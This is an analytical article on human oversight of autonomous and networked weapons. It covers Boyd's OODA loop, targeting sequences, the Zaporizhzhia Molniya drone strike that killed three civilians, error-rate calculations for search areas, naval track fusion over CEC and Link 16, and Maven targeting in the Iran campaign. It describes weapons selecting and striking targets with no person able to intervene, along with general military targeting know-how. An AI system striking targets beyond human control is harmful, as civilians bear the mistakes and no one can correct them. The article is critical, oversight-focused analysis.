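# Human Oversight of Stand-Alone and Networked Autonomous Weapons

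## The decision loop, and what makes a weapon stand-alone or networked

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of object. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, so a landmine meets the definition, as does a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The ICRC (2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon cannot determine in advance exactly who or what it will strike.

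A stand-alone weapon, once activated, selects its target using only its own sensors and stored data. A networked weapon attacks a target that other sensors or systems have at least partly found, identified or assigned. Armed forces have worked towards such networks under the name network-centric warfare, which connects sensors, decision makers and soldiers so that they share one awareness of the battlefield (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020, *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*). Whether a weapon is stand-alone or networked does not determine how much a person does. For example, a person may pick every target for a networked missile, while a stand-alone missile may operate with nobody watching it. Military writers usually work out where the person fits by starting from a model of combat decisions that is about fifty years old.

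### One engagement, step by step

John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, divided decision-making in conflict into four steps, known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act.

Suppose a crew with a short-range missile launcher guards a power station at night. The loop starts with observation, when the crew's radar picks up a small object flying low toward the site. The crew then compares the radar return with everything else it knows, including a drone warning an hour ago, a nearby airfield where light aircraft land, a false alarm last week, and its training drills. Boyd calls this orientation. The crew decides that the object is an attack drone and fires. Then it looks again, and whatever it finds (an explosion, a miss, a distress call on the radio) starts the loop again.

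Boyd's full diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, adds labels and arrows to the simple four-step loop. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". The crew's shot thus tests its guess that the object is hostile, and if the object is a light aircraft, the crew may learn this only after firing. Feedback arrows run from decision and action back to observation. Two more arrows, which Boyd called "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One leads to observation, since a crew that expects drones will tend to read an ambiguous return as a drone. The other bypasses the decision and leads straight to action, as when a well-drilled crew fires on recognition without deliberating.

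Boyd's orientation step includes cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of taking all this apart and recombining it. He gave orientation more weight than any other step. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) quotes him as writing "Orientation is the Schwerpunkt", using the German word for the point of main effort.

An autonomous weapon's equivalent of orientation is much more limited. It consists of the target profile and the software that applies it, both normally fixed before activation. If the crew at the power station hears a pilot's voice on the radio, it can drop the idea that the object is a drone. A weapon that matches size, speed and heading against a profile cannot correct a mistaken match unless a designer has built in a way to do so or a person can still reach the weapon in time.

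### The trouble with speed

The decision loop is popularly understood as a race won by the side that completes it faster. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this reading. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, predicts automated, nearly instant decisions beyond human cognitive limits, but warns about accountability and misuse.

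The popular emphasis on speed has a basis in Boyd's own work. He ended an early briefing on air combat with the line "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives". According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he described the four steps as a straight sequence as late as 1989, and drew the diagram with its many arrows only in the 1990s. But his fuller theory covers more than speed. Brown and Osinga stress that relative tempo matters more than absolute speed, and that an opponent can learn the pattern of a constant fast rhythm. Speed also helps a side little if it misreads events. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank study, the advantage Boyd had in mind likewise comes from disrupting the opponent's orientation.

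Daniels, an analyst at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, has a different objection to reading the loop as a matter of speed. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), he argues that a quick decision can be poor or badly timed. He also doubts that the model scales. Boyd built it for one pilot against another, with few inputs, whereas a headquarters contains many people whose loops run at different paces and depend on each other. Bad information can enter wherever one loop depends on another. Brown and Osinga have a partial reply, which is that Boyd did describe nested loops, with small units cycling quickly inside the slower rhythm of their commanders. This answers the charge that he overlooked the complication, but it doesn't fix the weak points between loops, which are more numerous in a network.

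For oversight, the most practical criticism of the simple loop is that it leaves out planning, system delays and criteria for when to stop, so speed looks like the whole aim. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*. They prefer the "dynamic OODA loop", a revision by the researcher Berndt Brehmer that includes the delays. A person's chance to stop a mistaken attack comes during those delays, so a process that removes them all also removes that chance.

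Success can make matters worse. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026) describes a unit whose first strikes go well, so its analysts keep confirming the patterns the system finds even as the information behind those patterns becomes outdated. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured.

Some critics even call the loop pseudoscience, too vague to falsify. Johnson (2022) reviews the dispute in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* and reports the defenders' reply that Boyd offered an analogy, not a tested model. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because an analogy cannot show that the faster side wins. It can still serve the much more modest purpose of showing where a person is involved in an attack.

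### From the loop to the targeting sequence

Armed forces have a more detailed checklist for targets that turn up during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting something that may be a target, and fixing means establishing where and what it is. Tracking keeps its recorded position current. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, check the rules and obtain approval. The last two steps are the attack and the assessment of its result.

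Most of this fits Boyd's loop easily. Finding and tracking are observation, engaging is action, and assessment is the feedback. Orientation is harder to place because the sequence has no step of that name. Much of it happens in "fix", where someone or something concludes that the object is a hostile drone and not a light aircraft. In a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, recorded in NATO (2016), Italy insisted that positive identification belongs to the fix step in such fast-moving cases. Formal approval comes two steps later, when someone or something other than the person approving the attack may already have identified the object.

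Any combination of these steps can be autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore want definitions to name the functions that run without a person instead of applying one label to the whole weapon. Even "find" involves gathering data, assessing it and flagging objects as hostile. In their comparison, a machine that follows a target a person has already identified raises few worries, while one that finds the target and then passes the tracking to a person raises many more, although a person takes part in both.

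Common definitions of autonomous weapons depend on whether the weapon itself both selects a target and applies force to it. A missile that steers itself to a building chosen by a person is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, however advanced its navigation. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition and states that it includes weapons whose operators can override them. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the ICRC's definition. In a network, software may find an object, identify it and propose the attack, and an officer may approve it after a glance. This arrangement is not an autonomous weapon under that definition, even though the officer may have contributed very little.

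### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks nothing until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the attack proceeds unless a person vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation.

Phrases such as "on the loop" are handy, but they don't specify the step at which the person enters or how long that person has. An operator with a veto is on the loop whether they have three seconds to use it or ten minutes. The phrases also don't distinguish someone who studies the video from someone who sees only a red symbol and a confidence score. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting while a human stays "on the loop" for the decision. On Boyd's account, this division is less reassuring than it sounds, because if software does the orienting, the person decides based on the software's interpretation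 of the situation.

The labels also leave out what people do beforehand. In a 2020 report, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute grouped the available controls into limits on the weapon's use (such as the types of target), control of the surroundings, and interaction between person and machine. Only the last resembles a position in a loop. A fence that keeps civilians out of a weapon's range, for example, controls the surroundings and protects them whether or not an operator is supervising the weapon.

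White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks the loop is already shrinking to "predict-act", in which a system forecasts what an object will do and attacks when its confidence passes a threshold that a commander set in advance. He wants commanders to accept this shift and focus on setting the thresholds and defaults, with "humans-before the-loop". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an essay on limits for autonomous weapons, argues instead that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use, and that some systems may have to run at human speed. White has the better case when a missile will arrive within seconds, because a preset threshold may be the only control available. His case is weaker in other situations. He warns that predictive models learn from past data and that an adversary can exploit events the data did not contain, and a threshold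 set in advance has the same weakness.

### Two links, four arrangements

A weapon can have a data link, a command link or both, and much confusion about networked weapons comes from treating the two as a single property. A data link carries information about targets to the weapon or its operators. A command link lets a person approve, redirect or stop the weapon, and may be as short as a switch in a cockpit. One radio can serve as both links, but either can exist without the other. For example, a missile may receive position updates over a link that nobody can use to call it off, while a gun that shares data with no other system may still have an operator beside it who can stop it.

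Crossing the source of the target data with the person's role gives four arrangements. The examples come from White and the ICRC.

| | A person approves or supervises | No person has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Own sensors only** | Operator connected: the Phalanx ship gun searches and fires on its own radar while an operator watches and can halt it | No operator: a sensor-fused munition, once released, searches for a vehicle's signature and attacks it |
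| **Shared data** | Human approval: an F-35 pilot fires on a picture that combines the aircraft's own sensors with reports from others | Automatic engagement: the Aegis air-defence system, in automatic mode, fires at a track that includes data from other ships |

The boundary between the table's columns is rough. The crew of an Aegis ship can also stop the firing if it notices the error soon enough, whereas nobody can call back the munition. Still, the table shows that a networked weapon is not necessarily a supervised one, though people often confuse the two. The Aegis ship has more information and more outside connections than the Phalanx gun, but in automatic mode it requires no more human agreement. A weapon working from its own sensors can also be under human control. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.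 Mines are the main exception.

A weapon can also move from one cell to another during use, so a label that fits at launch may soon be wrong. A crew that approves each shot on a quiet day may switch to automatic fire when many missiles arrive together. An aircraft that loses its data link falls back on its own radar. Lundgren and Wood imagine armed drones on a reconnaissance flight whose human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" halfway through. White reports that cheap attack drones in Ukraine complete the last stretch by themselves under heavy jamming. If the pilot had already picked the target, such a drone is no longer supervised, but it still isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

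The type of weapon that leaves more room for human judgement, stand-alone or networked, may not be the type that better contains mistakes. A networked weapon can use distant sensors, which may detect an object earlier and give a person longer to judge it, but the network may also spread one wrong identification to every weapon that uses the data. A stand-alone weapon's mistake is usually confined to that weapon, unless every copy has the same flaw, but it may happen where nobody can intervene.

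## How a weapon selects a target with its own sensors

In a stand-alone attack, people make most of their decisions before the weapon has detected anything. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to look for armoured vehicles in a valley behind the front line. The commander chooses which part of the valley the drone may search, how long it may stay there and which target profile it carries. Staff may study recent photographs for farms and roads, and pick an hour when few civilians are about. If the drone has no command link, people have no further control over it after launch.

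The drone flies to the area and searches it with a camera. Its software picks out objects in the pictures and scores each one by how closely it matches the target profile. When a score passes a threshold, the drone selects the object as its target and strikes it. Otherwise it keeps searching until its time or battery runs out.

In older weapons, the target profile is a handful of measurements, such as a radio frequency or a range of speeds. For newer ones, developers train software on thousands of labelled pictures, from which it forms its own patterns. The software can recognise a tank from an angle that no training picture showed. But nobody can check the resulting profile by reading it line by line, so developers have to test it on more pictures, which may not resemble the battlefield. Smoke, camouflage, bad weather and damaged surroundings can all cause errors, according to *Nvidia-powered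 Russian AI drones can select targets without human control*, an analysis in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi.

Somebody also has to set the threshold. A high threshold makes the drone pass over some real targets, while a low one makes it attack more things that only look like targets, so whoever sets it is deciding how much risk to impose on civilians. The score covers only what the developers trained the software to recognise. As Mathrubhumi points out, software can identify a propane tank without registering whether civilians are standing next to it. A person watching the same video might notice them and hold back.

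### Last-mile guidance

Many weapons that news reports call AI drones do not select their own targets. With last-mile guidance, a remote pilot finds the target on a video feed and marks it. Software then steers the drone over the remaining distance, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal.

A Ukrainian interceptor drone, which its makers tested in combat in the Kharkiv region in June 2026, works on a similar principle. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described the procedure in InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026). An operator sees the incoming attack drones on a screen, chooses one and clicks once. The interceptor flies out and, when it gets near, uses its software to recognise the attacking drone and home in on it. Fedorov said the technology automates 95% of the interception. The remaining 5% includes the choice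 of target, so the percentage is a poor measure of who is in control.

Last-mile guidance software may lose the marked object and lock on to something beside it, but a person has still looked at a specific object and decided to attack it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, writing that such systems may fly without direct human control but typically don't find, select and engage targets by themselves.

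The difference may not be visible from the outside. A Ukrainian brigade uses a drone called Bumblebee, from a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), its software can pick a target from a stored database, lock on and guide the drone to impact, and the drone can work with or without a pilot.

### Older weapons that select their own targets

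Weapons that select targets, such as the Phalanx ship gun described earlier, are much older than current AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters whose signals match those on its stored list.

The Harpy and the Phalanx both use crude target profiles, but very few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar or fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. The Phalanx also covers only the few kilometres around its own ship, and its crew can see much of what is there. Cameras can now recognise trucks and fuel tanks, most of which are civilian property. The newer software is far more capable than the Harpy's signal matching, but it is often used for tasks in which mistakes are easier to make and more likely to kill civilians.

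### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. The head of the regional administration first said that it had hit the station, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). Later reports put the death toll at three. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

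Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that nobody had been piloting the drone. According to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team, people had programmed it to fly to this petrol station, where it was to choose the exact point of impact itself. That point was most likely the propane tanks, because the drone's developers had trained it to recognise and strike such tanks.

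Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three people therefore died in a crash, whether or not the software had picked a target by then. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is right, but they also selected a petrol station in a city. A human pilot might have seen the wall or the people and turned away, but might also have pressed on under orders to hit the station, and piloted drones hit walls too.

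The best-supported part of the case for calling the drone autonomous is that nobody was flying it by radio. Five days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had described another drone of the same type, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya. It had a camera and a computer but no control antenna (InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026)). Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that by 3 July he was saying Russia had begun to use the autonomous version in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia. The drone that killed the three people also had no antenna, according to the investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation, explains that it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

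But a drone without an antenna doesn't necessarily select its own target. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no signal from an operator, and pilots control some drones in this war through a fibre-optic cable. A camera and a computer narrow the possibilities, but the drone may use both only to navigate. Investigators found terrain images on the computer that the drone could use to follow landmarks.

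The crucial evidence is the code in the drone's computer. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer was not encrypted and that its code showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. If they are right, the drone could select targets in the sense that matters here. But the public has only their word for what the code contains, and they belong to one side in the war.

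The hardware is better confirmed. Before the Times investigation, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the recovered Molniya contained. Reporters then photographed the computers in the debris of two drones, and Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. This establishes which computer those two drones carried, but not what the software did. Meduza also observes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The accounts differ on which drones the computers came from. Kramer writes that investigators found them in debris "from this attack and others", whereas The Insider mentions only the wreckage of other drones.

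An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, makes the Ukrainian account more believable. Ukrainian intelligence claimed in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets with AI, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Bondar (2026), a researcher at CSIS, concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in the V2U. She based this on its behaviour in combat, its onboard computer and its lack of the parts an operator would need to control it. The last point is less certain, because Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* lists a radio relay among the V2U's equipment. Different batches may have carried different parts.

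Bondar told the Times that the July strike would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system caused civilian deaths. She had reason to word this carefully, because her own April report already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) restated her claim as the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop". That is wrong under the ICRC's definition, which includes landmines, because Russian mines have killed many Ukrainian civilians.

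It is very likely that nobody was controlling the drone when it hit the wall, and fairly likely that it carried software for selecting its own point of impact. The idea that it was heading for the propane tanks is an inference from the code and the destination. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been trying out such drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, but they could not explain the choice of targets.

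### The Ukrainian test of 2024

Such drones may have killed people in this war before the Zaporizhzhia strike. A report that surfaced on 10 June 2026 described a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. As Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) retells it, ten drones went into a "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked Russian soldiers without human input. At least two soldiers died, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. He quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

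In this account, the human decision was where to use the drones. If only enemy soldiers were there, the drones were unlikely to hit civilians by mistake. Otherwise, the software had to distinguish the soldiers from everyone else, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests that anyone expected it to do so.

The evidence for the test is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. The claim comes from Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz nevertheless treats the test as an established fact, which one developer's account is not enough to support. Proof may never turn up. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no connection may leave no operator logs or video, so any count of the dead has to come from another drone or from someone who visited the site.

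A later statement by Fedorov, who was by then out of office, makes the story more plausible. He said that Ukraine's forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. So Ukraine had at least begun such tests by the summer of 2026, but only one man has claimed that it had done so two years earlier.

### Why the size of the search area matters

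A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the limits that people set before launch. Suppose a drone searches 4 square kilometres, each containing 5 look-alikes (objects that resemble the target profile but are not targets). A tractor might be a look-alike for an armoured vehicle. The drone then meets 20 look-alikes, and suppose its software has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one.

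The chance of correctly rejecting one look-alike is 0.98. The chance of rejecting all 20 is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is what remains:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Few people who are told that the software is "98% reliable" would guess that one search in three goes wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other areas and for software that makes half as many mistakes.

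| Area searched | Look-alikes met | Chance of a wrong acceptance at 2% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 km² | 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 4 km² | 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 8 km² | 40 | 55% | 33% |

Halving the search area from 4 to 2 square kilometres reduces the risk of a wrong acceptance from 33% to 18%. Halving the software's error rate has the same effect, but that may take engineers years, while a commander can reduce the search area in a minute. To keep the risk to 5% with software that has a 2% error rate, a commander would have to limit the search to about half a square kilometre. The choice of place matters just as much, because in a town with ten times as many look-alikes, a search of 4 square kilometres would have a 98% chance of including a wrong acceptance.

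Limits on time work in a similar way. A drone that keeps moving over new ground searches twice the area in twice the time. One that circles over the same ground still encounters new look-alikes as people and vehicles arrive, and the photographs that staff studied before launch become less accurate by the hour. Because limits on area and time determine how many chances the software has to make a mistake, it makes sense to count them as human control even though nobody is watching the drone.

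The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, meaning that wrongly accepting one look-alike doesn't make another mistake more likely. This is often untrue. If all 20 objects are the same model of tractor, the software may well accept all of them or none. With the same 2% chance for each object, the true risk of at least one mistake could be from 2%, if the mistakes always coincide, to 40%, if they never do. The lower figure can mislead, because in that case the same software would make the same mistake wherever that tractor appears.

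The 33% risk of a wrong strike also applies only if the drone doesn't find a real target first. Suppose the area contains exactly one real target, the drone is equally likely to come across it at any point in the search, and the software never fails to recognise it. The risk then falls to about 18%, because the drone often strikes the real target before it has met all the look-alikes. A wrong strike is therefore nearly twice as likely when the targets have already left the area as when one is certain to be there, so good intelligence before launch also protects civilians.

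These figures leave out two kinds of harm. If the drone correctly recognises a tank with a family sheltering beside it, the calculation counts this as a success. It would also leave out the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone crashed on the way.

### Are such weapons more discriminating than shells?

Kramer reports that some experts, who are not named, argue that weapons should in future be required to carry AI. An ordinary artillery shell falls on its aim point whatever is there, but a weapon with sensors has at least a chance of avoiding the wrong target. This is a strong argument. If a crew fires a shell at a parked rocket launcher, and the launcher drives off while a bus pulls up in its place, the shell hits the bus, whereas a drone with a decent target profile might not attack it.

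But the software in this example only checks a spot that people have already chosen and calls off the attack if the target isn't there, so it can only prevent strikes. That benefit is not an argument for drones that search several square kilometres, because their software can cause strikes on objects that no artillery crew would have aimed at.

The comparison with unguided shells also makes the drone look somewhat better than it should. Gunners in Ukraine often have a reconnaissance drone overhead, so a person may be watching the target until shortly before they fire. Even if the shell lands off target, someone has judged what the target is, whereas a drone that searches alone may hit an object precisely without anyone having judged what it is.

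How well the software can distinguish military objects from civilian ones depends heavily on the profile. Tanks have a distinctive shape, and civilians don't drive them. But soldiers near the front often travel in ordinary cars and pick-up trucks, and a camera image of the vehicle alone doesn't show who owns it. Russia's propane-tank profile fails even if the software recognises the tanks perfectly, because propane tanks at a city petrol station are normally civilian property.

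*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, found that drones with machine learning could carry out tasks they had been trained for but could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human help. Newer models may do better, but public accounts of the Russian and Ukrainian drones include no error rates. Without those rates, nobody outside the two armed forces can work out how large a search area would be safe.

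## How a networked weapon is given its target

Choosing a networked weapon's target involves a series of smaller conclusions, which software and people often reach in different places. Suppose a cruise missile flies low over the sea toward a destroyer while an aircraft behind it jams the destroyer's radar. A cruiser 50 kilometres away has a clearer view from another angle. The destroyer's captain may have to decide whether to shoot at something the destroyer's own sensors haven't detected. The table follows the object from the first radar echo to the interception.

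| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes | A measured distance and direction | Software |
| Track creation | Several measurements in a row | A numbered track with a position and speed | Software |
| Track matching | Tracks or measurements from several ships | A conclusion about which of them belong to the same object | Software, though operators may settle conflicts |
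| Fusion | Matched measurements | One estimate of position and speed | Software |
| Identification | Speed, route, IFF replies and other reports | A label such as "friend" or "hostile" | Software that applies people's rules, or an operator |
| Choice of weapon | The track, its label and the ships in range | A recommended ship and missile | Software recommends and a person chooses |
| Approval | The track, its label and the recommendation | An order to fire | A person, except in automatic mode |
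| Launch | The order and a predicted meeting point | A missile in flight | Software |
| Updates in flight | New measurements of the target | Course corrections | Software |

Software usually completes the first four steps before any person judges the object.

### From an echo to a label

A single radar echo may come from a wave or a flock of birds, so software creates a track only after several echoes fit a plausible path. The crew and the ship's computers then use the track to represent the object.

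Matching tracks is hard because two ships never measure exactly the same position for the same object. Each ship's estimates of its own location and its radar's direction are slightly off. Software estimates these offsets by comparing the ships' measurements, a process engineers call gridlock. It then checks whether the remaining differences in position, course and speed are small enough for the two tracks to be the same object. If it wrongly merges two objects, a friendly aircraft may get the label of a nearby missile. If it wrongly splits one object into two tracks, the crew may see a second attacker that doesn't exist.

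Fusion combines the matched measurements and gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. A common method weights each measurement by the inverse square of its typical error. Suppose the cruiser's radar is typically off by 30 metres and another ship's by 60. The cruiser's measurement then counts four times as much, so if the two differ by 50 metres, the combined estimate is 10 metres from the cruiser's. This improves the position estimate but not necessarily the identification, because measurements from ten radars may agree on where an object is without showing whether it is a missile or a fighter.

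Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps a ship determine whether an aircraft is friendly. The ship sends a query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, and a neutral aircraft doesn't have the military codes. Navies therefore combine IFF with rules about an object's speed and its position relative to borders and air routes.

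The resulting labels can be little more than assumptions. In 1994 the US Navy fired missiles at target drones near Puerto Rico to test its Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which lets ships share radar data. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by the system's designers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the test display. Most tracks were labeled "unknown assumed friendly" and the drone was labeled "unknown assumed enemy", with only a letter E to distinguish the two symbols.

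### Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability

US forces have used Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network, since the 1980s, and NATO and other allies use it too. Its users mainly exchange processed information in fixed formats. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a manufacturer's guide, lists the messages. One reports an air track, another passes on identification friend or foe (IFF) information, and others assign missions to aircraft or send directions to a weapon. If two track numbers turn out to belong to the same object, another message specifies which to keep.

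Units on Link 16 take turns transmitting in time slots of 1/128 of a second. A unit's slots commonly come every 3, 6 or 12 seconds, and a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in 12 seconds. Target reports sent this way can warn a crew of what is coming, but they are usually too old to guide an interceptor onto a fast target.

CEC shares the radar measurements themselves, fast enough for one ship to use another's radar almost as if it were its own. Each ship's processor receives all the measurements and builds the tracks independently. According to the US Navy, the processors use identical algorithms, so each crew sees the same air tracks. An operator on one ship can enter identification rules for the whole network. CEC works alongside Link 16 and can pass its combined tracks to it. NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships and their combat systems, calls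 CEC a cornerstone of the Aegis air-defence system.

Agreement between two ships about an object's identity can be stronger evidence on Link 16 than on CEC. Two crews on Link 16 may each have judged the object with their own sensors, although a crew may also adopt a label it receives. If the crews disagree, a message can report the conflict. Two CEC ships with the same measurements, algorithms and rules will produce the same label even when it is wrong. A captain who asks the other ship for a second opinion may therefore learn nothing new, unless somebody there has separate evidence, such as a sighting.

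### Firing at something the ship has not seen

CEC can help the destroyer in two ways. The first is cueing, in which the destroyer uses the cruiser's data to aim its radar at the missile's reported position. The radar concentrates its energy there and accepts a fainter echo than usual, because an object is likely to be present. If this works, the destroyer tracks the missile with its own radar.

If the destroyer still detects nothing, it can fire using the cruiser's data. The cruiser's radar measures the target more often, and the destroyer launches an interceptor and steers it with those measurements. In the last part of its flight, the interceptor used in the 1994 tests, the Standard Missile-2, homes in on radar energy reflected from the target. The destroyer therefore has to point a radar beam at a target it cannot detect, and it uses the cruiser's data to aim the beam.

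A radar beam from the destroyer cannot reach a target below the horizon. *Mountain Top* (1997), which covers a later series of tests, describes a concept in which networked aircraft track a distant cruise missile and point the final radar beam at it from above. Newer interceptors such as the Standard Missile-6 carry their own radar for the last stage.

The first engagement on remote data was a fairly easy test against a high-altitude drone. The testers restricted the firing ship's own reporting so that it had to rely on the other cruiser's radar. The designers' text names USS Anzio as the firing ship, but one of their captions reverses the two cruisers' roles. Later tests were harder, with drones flying just above the sea under heavy jamming. The designers report that the interceptors came within lethal distance "in almost all cases" but give no exact figures.

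They also write that firing on remote data is "essentially transparent" to the operators, meaning the crew doesn't have to do anything differently. That is convenient in a fight, but it also means a crew may not notice that a track depends entirely on another ship's radar. Operators can open a display that lists the contributing sensors, if they have a reason and time to look.

People have more influence over how the network is arranged. Commanders decide where to put the ships, and *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning tool that shows which areas up to eight cruisers could defend using each other's data. An operator can also switch on rules that recommend which ship should fire. Once the missile is close, the captain mostly has to work with those earlier choices.

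### Land targets and the Maven Smart System

US forces identify many land targets in a similar sequence, though with more kinds of data and usually more people. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

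Suppose a drone films a missile launcher under some trees. Image-recognition software labels the launcher and puts a yellow box around it on a user's screen. An analyst can confirm or correct the label after comparing it with other data. The user then selects the launcher, and an algorithm uses factors such as distance, time and fuel to rank the aircraft and other units that could attack it. The user can order the strike in the same program and watch the result.

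Maven therefore covers most of the steps in the table, but it is not a weapon, and people still do much of the work around it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines the process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile a database of possible targets and a list of off-limits places, such as schools. A specialist matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the results into orders.

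Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. But a person can make that decision by clicking on a yellow box, so the promise doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the target carefully.

CSIS argues that, because people can validate the software's labels, Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". A validation step alone doesn't establish this without evidence of how often the labels are wrong and how often reviewers notice. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran.

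### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets.

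Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on that scale. But the White House figure covers all targets US forces struck. It doesn't show how many Maven's software found, how many were already on lists before the war, or how many the system merely displayed.

The claims about speed are also hard to interpret. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, he wrote that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may be measuring different parts of the process, but he doesn't define either one.

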